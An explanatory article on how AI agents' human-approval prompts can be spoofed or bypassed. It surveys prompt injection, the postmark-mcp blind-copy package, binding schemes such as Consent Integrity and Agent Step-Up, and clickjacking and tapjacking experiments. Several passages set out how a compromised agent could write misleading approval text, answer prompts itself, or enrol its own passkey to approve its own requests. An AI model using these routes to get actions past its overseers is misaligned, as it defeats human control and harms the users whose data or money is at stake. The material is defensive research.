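# How reliable is human approval when the approval screen can be forged?

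## What an approval is supposed to prove

Software often asks for a person's permission before it does something consequential. Phones ask before letting an app use the camera, banks ask for a code before moving money, and websites ask before storing cookies. An *approval* is the click, tap, code or signature with which the person allows that specific action. The *approval interface* is everything the person sees and touches while deciding, including the text, the buttons and the device. Companies generally treat an approval as proof that the person knew of the action and wanted it. That inference depends on the interface showing what the approval will authorize, and a *spoofed* interface shows something else.

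AI products now use the same arrangement for agents. An *agent* is an AI system that acts through tools such as a browser, an email account or a shell (the text window where programmers type commands). If a user asks an agent to send Anna the March sales report, it can find the file, write a covering note and send the email itself. Because nobody can reliably unsend an email, many products make the agent wait for a person's approval before sending it.

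Suppose the approval screen reads "Send March report to Anna?" and the person clicks "Approve". The report then goes to both Anna and a stranger whose address never appeared on the screen.

Something close to this happened in September 2025. A developer had published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, and people installed it so that their agents could send email. Postmark, the email company whose name the package used, wrote that the developer built trust over 15 versions and then, in version 1.0.16, added hidden code that sent a blind copy of users' emails to an outside server. Approving every message would not have protected users, because the tool added the extra recipient after approval. Even an accurate display of the agent's request would have shown only the intended recipient.

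### Five conditions

For the click to prove that the person wanted that email sent, five things must hold:

1. What the screen shows about the action is true and omits nothing that matters.
2. The person looks at it and understands it.
3. The person is free to refuse.
4. The person meant the click for this control.
5. The action that runs is the action the person approved.

Any of these can fail while the other four hold.

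Agents have made it harder to ensure that the approval screen is accurate. Weng (2026) points out in *What You Approve Is What Executes* that coding agents write the summaries that people approve. A summary such as "Send March report to Anna?" is *narration*, the agent's own description of what it is about to do, and nothing forces it to match the action. An attacker can exploit this through *prompt injection*, which is hiding instructions in content that an agent reads. In an example from *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026), a user asks for a summary of an email, and the agent follows an instruction in the email to forward all files to an outsider.

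An accurate description can also leave out the most important fact. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions in a vendor's note mislead the agent into copying raw invoice rows into report.csv, and it asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool, the recipient is correct, and the file name is unremarkable, but nothing in the request shows where the file's contents came from.

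Even a complete screen doesn't help a person who has stopped reading it. This can happen through *habituation*, in which people respond less to something they see repeatedly. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a single task such as reorganizing a login module can trigger dozens of prompts, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" and reports that users accept 93% of prompts, though that figure alone doesn't show how many of those approvals were careless. People who do read may have little to compare the screen with. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that people often understand agents mainly through what they can see.

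Freedom to refuse is easy to take away. A *dark pattern* is an interface design that steers people toward a choice they would not otherwise make, such as a cookie notice with a bright "Accept all" button and no button for declining. *Invisible Consent*, a study of how AI agents handle cookie notices, used mock websites with that design and others with pre-checked boxes or manipulative wording. A person can also lose that freedom after agreeing. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes workflows in which one agent passes work to another. If the user then withdraws consent, the second agent may act as if the user still consented, and outside recipients may already have the data.

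A click also proves little if the person meant to click something else. *Clickjacking*, also called UI redressing, is getting a person to click a control they cannot see or do not recognize, as when an invisible "Pay" button lies over a video's "Play" button. The person presses "Pay" but meant only to play the video. For highly sensitive decisions, *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* suggests authentication in place of a yes/no prompt. Requiring a fingerprint or passcode makes a stray or stolen click less likely to count as approval, but it only establishes who is present. The text on the approval screen may still be false.

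An approval should also work only for the exact action that was on the screen, a guarantee engineers call *binding*. The postmark-mcp package was written to break it, but the guarantee can also fail without an attacker if something changes between the click and the action. For example, a person might approve a message to "sales-team", and an outside contractor might join that list before the message goes out. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* tested 1,377 action proposals written by real agents in four controlled environments. When the approval covered only the tool, the session or the arguments of the call, 7.8% of the proposals ended in an unsafe effect wider than the approved one. The environments were set up to study this failure, so the figure does not estimate how often it happens in everyday use.

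### Who shapes the screen

Three parties can influence what the person sees, and their interests differ. An outside attacker wants to get a particular action approved unnoticed, like the copy to the stranger, and usually has to work through something the person already trusts, such as a web page, an incoming email, or an installed tool. A service that profits from approval has much more control because it designs the interface. It seldom needs to lie, since it can make refusing tedious or ask again the next day. The third party, the AI that writes the request, is new. Older dialogs mostly showed text that a programmer had fixed in advance, but an agent writes a new description each time and may base it on material that an attacker wrote.

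Researchers have not studied the three equally. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems that let users set permissions for agents. Ten treat the agent as benign but fallible, six count third-party tools as possible adversaries, and only one considers the company that provides the agent. Six define no adversary at all. These choices determine which cases a design can handle. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its own permission system with nearly the case above, an agent that asks to email a financial report. Its threat model excludes malicious tool servers, so it does not cover the postmark-mcp package.

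An approval screen can be wrong without being forged. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it goes beyond what the user would allow while trying to help, it makes an honest mistake, a prompt injection redirects it, or it is misaligned and pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it was not seeing the last of these in practice at the time. In one of its examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. If the agent had asked for approval at that point, its request would have been wrong but not deceptive.

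Honest errors are not designed to fool the approver and often leave a clue on the screen, such as an unfamiliar job number, whereas a forger will pick the wording that the approver is least likely to question. The *catch rate*, the share of dangerous requests that an approver refuses, is therefore probably higher for honest errors than for forgeries, so a good test result on errors should not reassure anyone about attacks. Anthropic took a related precaution in Claude Code's auto mode, where an AI model reviews actions in place of a person. This reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actual tool calls, but none of the agent's own prose, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision, a protection that human approvers rarely have.

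### Where AI products ask today

Most agent products ask users for approval. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent products as of the end of 2025: 12 chat applications, five browser agents and 13 systems for automating business tasks. It rates how independently each product works by the user's role, on a scale from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. Of the 21 products Wang and colleagues examined in April 2026, 15 ask for approval while the agent is working, 16 let users limit in advance which files, tools or networks the agent can reach, and 14 let users write rules for the agent. Many products combine these controls.

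How much a single click covers varies widely. The examples here come from Wang and colleagues.

| Form of approval | What one click covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Per command | One command | Claude Code, Cursor, Manus |
| Per plan | A whole plan, before the work starts | Devin, with a further review of the finished code |
| At a boundary | A step that leaves the sandbox, a sealed-off working area | Codex |
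| Standing permission | Later actions of the same kind, for a session or permanently | "Always allow" in Claude Code, session-wide grants in Copilot CLI |

A standing permission barely counts as approval of a specific action, since the person has not seen most of what it authorizes. In Li and colleagues' example, clicking "Always Allow" on the financial report also authorizes every later email, to any recipient and with any attachment. An email next week could go only to the stranger, and no dialog would appear.

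Approval screens also differ in how much they show. ChatGPT Actions and Manus, in its default setting, show little more than a request to allow the action. Claude Code shows the raw command, which programmers can judge but most other people can't. Previews that mark every change in a file give the approver far more information, but Wang and colleagues found that the most detailed displays accompany file edits and whole plans, while the common per-command prompt shows the least.

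Some products do not ask when a user would expect them to. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that fell under a permission, but its agent mode, which drives a remote browser, offered no way to set permissions and opened Gmail freely. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though they had chosen the setting "Needs approval". They conclude that asking the user by default can create the appearance of control while actual control shrinks. These products change quickly, so some details may be out of date. In Claude Code's auto mode, an AI reviewer can let a risky command run with no person involved, which qualifies a claim by Wang and colleagues that no deployed system trusts an AI model alone to judge whether an action is safe.

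### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can establish what an approval system needs to be trustworthy. Weng gives formal conditions for an accurate display, for binding, and for a *trusted path*, a channel between the person and trusted software that no other program can imitate, cover or answer. Weng expressly excludes the question of whether people understand an accurate display, so a design could satisfy every condition and still fail if the person never reads the screen.

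In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, 80 volunteers approved or denied agents' requests, 20 on each of four interfaces. The group with a conventional prompt approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests. A group that also saw the exact details of the action, the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps approved 39. Another group saw the same facts rearranged around the consequence of the action, and approved 29. The added facts seem to have helped a good deal. It is unclear whether the rearrangement helped, because the adjusted difference between the two groups was compatible with no effect. Half of the requests were malicious, far more than on an ordinary working day, and people who expect trouble may well read more carefully.

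Records from deployed products come from ordinary use, with people's own files and money at stake, but they usually don't show what the person was thinking when they clicked. A log entry for an approval looks the same whether the person studied the request for a minute or clicked out of reflex, and it seldom includes an independent judgment of whether the request was safe.

Incidents prove that a failure can happen outside the laboratory, but they don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many similar approvals went well or how many failures stayed hidden. The numbers reported with them also deserve suspicion. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* reports an estimate by the security company Koi Security that the postmark-mcp package may have affected 300 organizations, assuming that about 20% of the people who downloaded it were actively using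 it. But the article gives the number of downloaders as 15,000, and 20% of that is 3,000. The figure of 300 is 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads that the article mentions elsewhere. The estimate that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were copied a day relies on the same 20% assumption.

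## Theory: the conditions for a binding approval

Engineers faced the problem of misleading screens long before AI agents existed. Operating systems needed login screens that other programs could not fake, digital signatures needed displays that matched the signed document, and online banks needed codes that a thief could not use to approve a different payment. Recent theories of agent approval draw on all of this work, but must also cover actions that are much harder to describe than a payment.

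### The trusted path

Suppose someone leaves a program running on a shared office computer, and the program draws an exact copy of the login screen. The next person types a password into it. That person could not detect the fake by looking more carefully, because an ordinary program can draw any picture that the operating system can.

The US Department of Defense addressed this problem in its criteria for grading secure computer systems. The criteria first appeared on 15 August 1983, according to the National Computer Security Center's *Guide to Understanding I&A*, and the department adopted them as a standard, with a few changes, in December 1985. They called for a trusted path that untrusted programs could not imitate, connecting a person at a terminal to the software that enforces the computer's security. Grade B2 required such a path for logging in, and only the user could open it. The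 stricter grade B3 extended the path to other sensitive moments, such as a change of security level, and also let the security software open it.

The best-known example is Ctrl+Alt+Delete, a key sequence that Windows reserves and handles before any ordinary program can react to it. On a computer that requires the sequence before login, a person who presses it reaches the real login screen even if a fake one was covering the display.

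This works because the person starts the exchange, but an agent's approval request usually appears unprompted when the agent reaches a risky step. The person then has to recognize a genuine dialog, so the design needs a feature that a forger can't copy, such as a separate device. Even then, the path only establishes which program made the request, so a genuine system dialog can still display a false sentence that the agent wrote.

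### What you see is what you sign

A digital signature is a number that a device computes from a document and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and changing a single character of the document makes the check fail. But nobody can do this arithmetic in their head, so the signer has to trust a screen to show what the device is signing.

The desired property is called "what you see is what you sign". Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?* credits the company's founder, Peter Landrock, and its technology chief, Torben Pedersen, with coining the phrase in 1998. Weber's *See what you sign* (1998) used nearly the same words, so the idea was probably already circulating.

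A signature can be mathematically valid even when the display misleads the signer. Scheibelhofer (2001), in *What You See Is What You Sign*, gives the example of a document with white text on a white background, which the signer commits to without seeing. Other documents contain small programs that change the displayed text depending on the date. Alsaid and Mitchell, in *Dynamic content attacks on digital signatures*, also discuss how a signature can stay valid although a later reader sees something different from what the signer saw. Scheibelhofer's remedy was that the display must be able to show everything the signature will cover, and must otherwise reject the document or at least warn the user.

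Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, call the slogan "intrinsically wrong". A signer never sees the bits of a document, only one of many possible representations of them. They propose a different requirement. If F<sub>S</sub> is the process that turns the document into a picture on the signer's screen, and F<sub>V</sub> is the process on the screen of whoever checks the signature, then

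F<sub>S</sub>(document) ≡ F<sub>V</sub>(document)

must hold at any later time and on any computer, where ≡ means "has the same meaning as". The two pictures need not look alike. A blurry fax of an order is still the same order if the recipient can read all of it.

Requiring a document to look the same on both parties' screens is a sensible minimum for contracts, where the parties may later disagree about what one of them signed. It is too weak for approvals, because both screens could hide the same clause, and an approver needs the display to match what the document will do.

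Even the basic version is hard to maintain in practice. *WYSIWYS Extensions to the Estonian ID Card Browser Signing Architecture* reports that when Estonians sign online with their national ID cards, the website supplies only a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the document. Signers cannot verify which document the hash belongs to.

### A code that fits only one payment

European payment law requires banks to follow this principle. A 2015 directive, quoted by the testing and certification company UL (2019), requires authentication that links each remote electronic payment to a specific amount and payee. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out what this *dynamic linking* involves. The payment provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and any change to either must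 invalidate it. The provider must also not accept a code more than once.

Suppose Maria approves a payment of 50 euros to A, and a thief intercepts her code and submits it with an order for 5,000 euros to B. An ordinary one-time code would work, since it shows only that someone has Maria's phone. A linked code has to fail. One way to build it is

c = f(k, amount, payee, n)

where k is a secret key, n is a number that the bank uses only once, and f is a function whose output nobody can predict without k. Maria's code is f(k, 50, A, n). When the thief's order arrives, the bank computes f(k, 5000, B, n), sees that the two do not match, and refuses. The code would fail for 50 euros to B as well. If the thief sends Maria's original order a second time, the single-use rule stops it. Banks can choose other constructions, because the regulation prescribes no technical solution, as the European Banking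 Authority has confirmed.

Now suppose the thief acts earlier. Malicious software on Maria's laptop sends the bank a request to pay 5,000 euros to B while the screen shows "50 euros to A". The bank issues f(k, 5000, B, n), Maria types it in, and the codes match, so the bank sends the money to B even though the linking worked as designed.

The regulation therefore also requires providers to protect the authenticity and integrity of what the payer sees throughout the process. If Maria's phone shows "5,000 euros to B" next to the code, she has a chance to notice. This helps only if the thief does not also control the phone. Under the regulation, if one authentication element is breached, the others must remain reliable. Providers must also add safeguards, such as a separate secure environment, when a general-purpose device like a phone handles any of these elements.

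Banks may skip the code for remote payments of up to 30 euros, as long as the payments since the last full check total no more than 100 euros or number no more than five. They may also skip it for payees on a list of trusted recipients, though adding someone to that list requires full authentication. These exemptions resemble the standing permissions in agent products, but "Always allow" often has no such limit.

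### Consent Integrity

An amount and a payee fit on one line. An email can have several recipients, hidden copies and attachments, and a shell command can do almost anything the computer can. In June 2026 Weng adapted the older ideas to this setting under the name *Consent Integrity*. A system has it if four conditions hold for every consequential action A:

1. **Truthful rendering.** The person sees a description R(A) that a trusted program, the mediator, computes from A itself and never from the agent's narration.
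2. **Faithfulness.** R(A) includes the facts that matter for security. Weng lists data leaving the machine and its destination, running code fetched from the network, reading passwords or keys, irreversible destruction, gaining extra privileges, and writing outside the agent's work area.
3. **Trusted path.** The description reaches the person, and the answer comes back, over a channel that the agent cannot draw on, cover or answer.
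4. **Binding to execution.** No other action can run under the consent that the person gave to R(A).

The March sales report email shows how the conditions differ. If the agent writes "Send March report to Anna?" itself, truthful rendering fails. If the mediator writes the request from the real email but lists only the main recipient, the rendering is truthful but not faithful. The trusted path fails if the agent can press "Approve" itself, and binding fails if the stranger's address is added to the email after the click.

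These conditions cover most of what the machine must do for an approval to be binding. The screen must be accurate, the click must be made on this approval control, and the action must match what the person approved. The conditions do not cover whether the person reads the screen or is free to refuse.

They also assume total mediation, Weng's term for the agent having no way to act except through the mediator. The mediator's position matters too, because to catch the hidden copies that the postmark-mcp package added, it would have had to inspect what the package sent out, not just the agent's call to it. Weng built software for describing actions and for binding, but only assumed total mediation and the trusted path.

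Weng compares agents with a hardware wallet, a small device for approving cryptocurrency payments. An attacker may control the owner's computer, but the wallet has its own trusted chip and screen, and the data it signs translates easily into an amount and an address. Agents have neither advantage. An attacker may have taken over the program that knows the most about the action, so the mediator has to work out what the action means without that program's help.

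It can be difficult for the mediator to describe an action in terms the person can judge, because a computer carries out actions as low-level operations. The mediator may detect only that a program is opening a connection to a numbered address and sending 48 kilobytes, when the person needs to know that the agent is uploading the customer list to an outside company. In Weng's worked example, the agent describes its action as applying recommended editor settings, while the mediator's display warns that the command runs code fetched from the network.

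Weng regards this translation problem as new, arguing that a signed document already has a meaning people can read. But Lioy and colleagues had pointed out that documents need translating too, so the problem is less new than Weng suggests. The difference is that an attacker can now choose the form. Scheibelhofer could require documents in a structured format, each type with a display template signed by a trusted authority, whereas a shell accepts any program, including one that is hard to decipher. This suggests that a faithful display is much easier for a tool with a few fixed fields, such as a payment form, than for a shell.

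### Admitting what the mediator cannot read

No analyzer can determine in advance what every possible program will do, so perfect faithfulness is impossible. Weng therefore defines a weaker version relative to a given analyzer. The mediator must display every relevant fact that the analyzer can reliably extract. If the analyzer can't classify an action, the mediator must mark that action as uninspectable or high-risk. The other three conditions are unchanged.

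The marking is there because an empty list of warnings could mean either that the analyzer interpreted the action and found nothing dangerous, or that it could not interpret the action at all. Weng uses the term *silent approval bypass* for a dangerous action that runs after approval although the mediator neither displayed the danger nor flagged the action. The goal is to prevent all such bypasses. When an unreadable program is marked, the approval screen is less helpful but doesn't falsely reassure the user.

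A command that runs a script called deploy.py contains the script's name but not its contents, so Weng's mediator opens the file and analyzes it. If the script stays within a limited set of harmless operations, the mediator clears it. If the script contains something recognizably dangerous, the screen lists the danger. If the mediator cannot find the file or determine the script's effects, it marks the action uninspectable.

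An analyzer could fully satisfy the weaker definition by marking every action uninspectable. Users would then see the same warning all day and learn to click through it. To avoid this, Weng's design keeps a list of trusted commands that can run without a prompt, but attackers can misuse trusted commands, and the prototype let some dangerous ones through. Lengthening the list reduces the number of prompts but allows more silent bypasses. Weng concludes that a mediator that only examines commands as they pass can adjust this trade-off but cannot eliminate it.

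### When an approval is independent of the agent

Companies often present an approval as a second safeguard, like the code a bank asks for in addition to a password. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, October 2026) sets two conditions for treating it as one. An attacker who has taken over the agent must still be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that runs.

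The number of safeguards does not determine whether an approval is reliable, because one attack can defeat several. A victim who types a password and a one-time code into the same fake website gives the attacker both. Kodathala and colleagues define an agent's reach as everything it controls: its memory, its tools, the computer it runs on, any passwords or keys stored there, and every channel it can read or write, including the chat with the user. An approval counts as independent only if an attacker with this reach can do none of the following.

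| The approval is | What the attacker can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | See or reconstruct a valid answer | The code arrives in a mailbox that the agent reads |
| Forgeable | Compute a valid answer without the user | The secret that generates the codes is on the agent's computer |
| Answerable | Reply in the user's place | A "yes" in the chat counts as approval, and the agent can post there |
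| Overlayable | Influence the request other than by changing the action, outside a box labeled as untrusted | The agent writes the dialog's title |
| Substitutable | Use the approval for a different action | The recipient changes after the click |
| Replayable | Use one approval twice, or in another session | One click sends two payments |

The formal definition requires that, for every attacker with realistic computing power who controls everything the agent can reach, the probability is negligible that an action runs without the user having approved either that action or a standing permission that covers it. The safeguard's location therefore matters. A *passkey*, a secret key that a device uses to sign login requests, can provide independence if it is on the user's phone, but not if it is on the agent's own computer.

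Kodathala and colleagues designed a system called Agent Step-Up to meet the criterion. The agent sends its request to a *gateway*, a program on a separate computer. The gateway converts the request into a standard record Δ, which lists the tool, the recipients and every other argument. It stores a copy of Δ and computes the record's hash, h(Δ). It then sends the user's phone a page with a description generated from Δ. If the user approves, the phone's passkey signs a value that incorporates h(Δ) and an identifier for this one approval. The gateway then runs its stored copy of Δ.

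In the email example, Δ contains Anna's address and the report. If the agent later submits a version that adds the stranger, the new record Δ′ has a different hash, so the gateway refuses it. If Δ included the stranger from the beginning, the signature will match, but the description on the phone lists both recipients. Agent Step-Up therefore handles both thefts from Maria, provided she reads the description.

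### What the proofs assume

The team checked a model of this system with Tamarin, a program that either proves a security property of a protocol or finds an attack on it. The modeled agent can request any action, see everything the gateway returns, and send the gateway any message, but it cannot break the cryptography. The proofs hold for any number of sessions, which testing could not establish.

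Tamarin returned the expected verdict on all 53 statements. Some of these were failures, because the team also modeled weaker designs to see where they would break. When the agent writes the description, the phone still signs the real action, but the person may have approved something else. An approval that does not name the action still works only once, but the agent can use it for a different action. A "yes" in the agent's own chat does not show that the person approved anything.

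For the full design, Tamarin proved that each approval works at most once without needing any special assumption. The central guarantee, that an action runs only if the person approved that action beforehand, needs three:

- The person decides from the trusted fields on the page and not from the agent's explanation, which the page also shows.
- *Enrollment*, the registration of a user's first passkey, is closed to everyone but the holder of the device.
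- The page is honest, so the request it shows is the one that the phone signs.

The team removed each assumption in turn, and Tamarin found an attack every time.

| Assumption removed | What can happen | What fails | What still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person decides from the trusted fields | The agent writes "send 5 to Alice" beside a payment of 500 to an attacker, and the person believes it | The guarantee that the person approved the action that ran | The user's phone signed the real action, and outsiders can verify this |
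| Enrollment is closed | The agent registers its own passkey for a user who has none, then approves its own requests | The guarantees about the person's approval, the user's signature, outside verification and the limits of standing permissions | Each approval works only once |
| The page is honest | The page shows one request and has the phone sign another | The guarantee that the person approved the action that ran, and the use of the signature as evidence of consent | The user's phone signed the action that ran, and outsiders can verify this |

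Some of these assumptions are easier for a company to secure than others. Closing enrollment takes only ordinary engineering. Agent Step-Up does it with a one-time token that reaches the user outside the agent's channels. The page is harder to guarantee because a passkey signs a value without displaying what it stands for. The agent can't alter the page, but whoever controls the gateway's website could. If a device displayed the action on its own screen before signing, as a hardware wallet does, the user would have to trust the device instead of the website.

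No engineer can guarantee which words a person will rely on. If the person believes a forged message that says "send 5 to Alice" and approves it, the system still produces a valid signature for a payment of 500 to the attacker. The victim then has to dispute a transaction that their own phone signed. Kodathala and colleagues therefore claim that the signature proves only what the device signed, unless all three assumptions hold. The mathematics does not justify treating every valid signature as proof of consent.

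The proofs also apply to a model, not to the roughly 5,600 lines of code in the gateway. The model assumes that different actions always produce different descriptions. The team checked this assumption in the real software by testing. The model does not cover free text that a standing permission leaves open, such as the body of a later email.

### Presentation without understanding

Weng's conditions do not address comprehension, and the Tamarin model represents a person as either deciding from the trusted fields or not. Experiments would have to test whether people read even accurate displays.

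The limit also applies to payments. A company can approve a whole batch at once, and the code must then be specific to the total amount and to all the payees. According to a question submitted to the European Banking Authority, one batch might contain thousands of account numbers. Computing a code for thousands is as easy as for one, but hardly anyone could check such a list for one fraudulent entry.

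A short, true description can also fail, because somebody has to decide which facts matter. In Hossain and colleagues' example, the file report.csv contains private invoice rows. Under Weng's list of security facts, the mediator would display that data is leaving the machine and where it is going, but it would not have to display where the file's contents came from. The user could understand the whole description and still approve the leak.

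Scheibelhofer tried to design signing software that accounts for whether the user understands the document. It would check whether the user could read the document's language, was color-blind, or lacked the education to follow the text, and could warn the user. Scheibelhofer also considered forcing people to view every part of a document before signing, but then suggested requiring only that they be able to view it, so that a boss who often signs the same kind of document from an assistant would not have to reread it each time.

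## Experiments with disguised buttons and forged pages

A victim of clickjacking doesn't know that there is anything to decide, unlike a boss who signs a document without rereading it. Jesse Ruderman warned browser developers in 2002 that transparent page elements could cause security problems, and Robert Hansen and Jeremiah Grossman named the attack in 2008. Researchers have since measured how often it works by paying people to watch videos or play games on rigged pages. Others have studied forged bank pages, where people know they are logging in but may miss the signs that the page is false.

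### How a click loses its meaning

A click is good evidence of intent if the person can see the control and where the pointer is, and has had time to take in both. In *Clickjacking*, Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues (2012) classify attacks by which of these conditions each one breaks.

*Target display integrity* means the person can fully see and recognize the control. An attacker can break it by making a button transparent or by covering part of a dialog. For example, a page could cover the recipient and amount in a PayPal checkout dialog but leave the "Pay" button visible. The victim would then press "Pay" on purpose without knowing whom they were paying or how much.

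*Pointer integrity* means the pointer on the screen marks the spot where a click will land. A web page can hide the real pointer and draw a false one some distance away. While the victim steers the false pointer onto a harmless link, the real one moves onto something else.

*Temporal integrity* means that the person has had enough time to understand what they are clicking. People need a few hundred milliseconds to react to a change on the screen, so if a page swaps one button for another just before a click, the click will usually land on the new button. Huang and colleagues compare this to a common software bug in which a program checks something and then uses it after it has changed. In a timing attack, the change happens between the person's decision and the click.

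The button is genuine in all these cases, so the company that owns it receives an ordinary click from a logged-in customer.

### Fake pointers and double clicks

Huang and colleagues ran their experiments in February 2012 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They offered 25 cents for a task of about a minute and did not mention security. Of 3,521 recruits, they excluded 370 who had taken part before and 1,087 whom they could not confirm as logged in to Facebook, which some versions of the task required. They had randomly assigned the remaining 2,064 to 27 groups. The attacks targeted only harmless copies of buttons.

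In one experiment, participants saw a loud video advertisement with a "skip this ad" link. The attack group saw a false pointer that drifted away from the real one, so that anyone who used it to click the link actually clicked "Allow" on a request to use their webcam. In this group, 31 of 72 people clicked "Allow". In a control group with the same page and a normal pointer, 4 of 68 did, possibly out of curiosity. Because participants were assigned to the groups at random, the false pointer almost certainly caused the difference.

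The researchers also removed the skip link for another group and told people to click "Allow" to skip the video, and 6 of 73 did so. The false pointer's 43% success rate may understate its effectiveness, because only about half of the control group tried to skip the advertisement. If the same share of the attack group tried, the trick worked on roughly 84% of those people.

In a second experiment, people were asked to double-click a button. After the first click, a window requesting access to their Google account appeared under the pointer, and the second click landed on its "Allow" button. The attack worked on 43 of 90 people, and many of the others escaped only because the window loaded slowly. Google had blocked other websites from embedding this window in their pages, a standard protection against transparent overlays, but the attack avoided that protection by opening the window separately.

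| Experiment | Version | Clicked "Allow" |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping an advertisement | Normal pointer | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| | False pointer, no defense | 31 of 72 (43%) |
| | False pointer, but the page cannot hide the real one | 12 of 72 (17%) |
| | False pointer, but the screen freezes when the real one comes near the dialog | 3 of 72 (4%) |
| Double-clicking | No defense | 43 of 90 (48%) |
| | The window ignores clicks for its first 250 milliseconds | 2 of 91 (2%) |
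| | The window ignores clicks until the pointer enters it from outside | 0 of 88 |

Freezing the screen works because it stops the false pointer, which breaks the illusion. A quarter-second delay worked nearly as well against the double-click attack as requiring the pointer to re-enter the window, and the experiment was too small to tell which was better. Huang and colleagues prefer re-entry because it doesn't make users wait and an attacker can't defeat it by stalling. A page could defeat a delay by pretending to test how steady the user's hand is and asking them to close their eyes and press the button after five seconds.

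Hidden buttons need a different defense, so the researchers built a prototype that compares a screenshot of a sensitive button with a fresh drawing of the button alone. If the two differ, something is covering the button or making it transparent, and the browser discards the click. The check added at most about 30 milliseconds. The researchers did not run a hidden-button attack on participants, so the human evidence covers only their defenses against pointer and timing tricks.

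### The game that needed no disguise

The highest attack success rate in the study, 98%, came from a game in which people clicked buttons as fast as they could for a chance to win $100. At some point, a Facebook "Like" button appeared under the real pointer while the player watched a false one, and 83 of the 84 players clicked it.

But 83 of 84 players also clicked the "Like" button in a version that openly showed it as the next target. When the target was the "Allow" button for a webcam, 69 of 71 clicked. The disguise therefore made no measurable difference to the total, so the 98% does not measure how many people clickjacking deceived.

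The recordings of mouse movements help explain this. Many players noticed the "Like" button, moved the pointer around it for several seconds, and then clicked anyway, perhaps to finish sooner or because they didn't mind. To exclude them, the researchers counted only players who clicked the first time their pointer entered the button. The disguised version tricked 78 of 84 players by this count, and a combination of defenses that included a half-second wait after the pointer entered the button reduced the figure to 3 of 73. Even with those defenses, 45 of the 73 players eventually clicked, most of them after they had been given time to see the button.

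In a survey after the game, some players denied clicking the button and said they would not have approved of it, but the recordings showed that they had hesitated over it and then clicked. Asking people afterwards is evidently an unreliable way to learn whether they meant to click.

### Visible for a full second

Huang also co-edited a proposed web standard based on these ideas, according to a post by Hill (2012) on the drafting group's mailing list. Under the proposal, a browser would deliver a click to a protected button only if the button had been fully visible for a minimum time, 800 milliseconds by default. In *Clickjacking Revisited*, Akhawe, He and colleagues (2014) tested whether this requirement would be enough. They built five games in which a fake "Like" button stayed in full view for at least a second before the decisive click, and 568 people played them.

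| What the player experienced | The human limit behind it | Clicked the "Like" button |
|---|---|---|
| The pointer seemed to veer off course | People correct a movement before they notice that the pointer is false | 99% of 71 |
| The action was in one corner and the mouse in another | People see little detail at the edge of their vision | 55% of 86 |
| A moving object changed color as a signal to click | A practiced response is hard to hold back | 53% of 62 |
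| A fast object had to be caught | Moving objects seem to be ahead of their true position | 29% of 79 |
| The game rewarded a fixed routine of click, move, click | The brain cannot easily cancel a practiced sequence once it has begun | 20% of 90 |

Akhawe and colleagues describe an intentional click as one in which the person pays attention to the button, understands what it is, and then acts. A browser can verify that the button was on the screen, but that doesn't show that the person did any of these things. A player may be looking elsewhere, misjudge the button's position, or notice it after the brain has already sent the command to click. The researchers conclude that keeping a button visible for a set time is necessary but not sufficient.

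Their percentages are less certain than that conclusion. They exclude players whose survey answers suggested that they clicked knowingly or would not have minded, and Huang's players had sometimes answered the same questions inaccurately. In the game with the veering pointer, the exclusions left 71 of 122 players, so the 99% is about 70 people, or 57% of everyone who played. No group played without a trick, so it is impossible to tell how many players would have hit the button by accident. Still, a safeguard meant to guarantee intent has failed if even 20% of players click without meaning to.

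The only strong defense that Akhawe and colleagues found was to require a second click, in a place the user cannot predict, to confirm the first. This slows down every action, and at the time Facebook asked for confirmation of a "Like" only when it suspected fraud. Touch screens are harder to defend because they have no pointer to show where the user is about to press, so defenses that track the pointer can't work. Four of the five tricks would also work on a touch screen.

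### Invisible screens on Android

Similar attacks on phones are often called *tapjacking*. *VsyncBreaker* (Cheng, 2026) traces several rounds of it on Android. Google gave apps a way to hide windows that other apps draw on top of them. But this protection didn't cover ordinary app windows, so attackers could use one to get around it. This vulnerability was catalogued in 2021 and later patched.

Beer, Squarcina and colleagues (2025), in *TapTrap*, describe an attack that doesn't need to draw a window on top of another app. When one Android app opens another, the new screen may fade or slide into view. A malicious app can choose an animation that leaves the new screen almost transparent. The user still sees the first app, but their taps go to the new screen, which might be a camera permission prompt. The malicious app needs no special permissions.

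Beer and colleagues tested the attack with a game in which people scored points by tapping small bugs. TU Wien Informatics' *TapTrap!* (2025) explains that the game could place a bug exactly where a button lay on the invisible screen. All 20 participants failed to notice at least one version of the attack. They did not necessarily miss every version, and the sample was small, but the result shows that the attack is practical. The team also examined 99,705 apps from Google's Play Store and found that 76.3% were vulnerable, but saw no sign that any app was exploiting the weakness.

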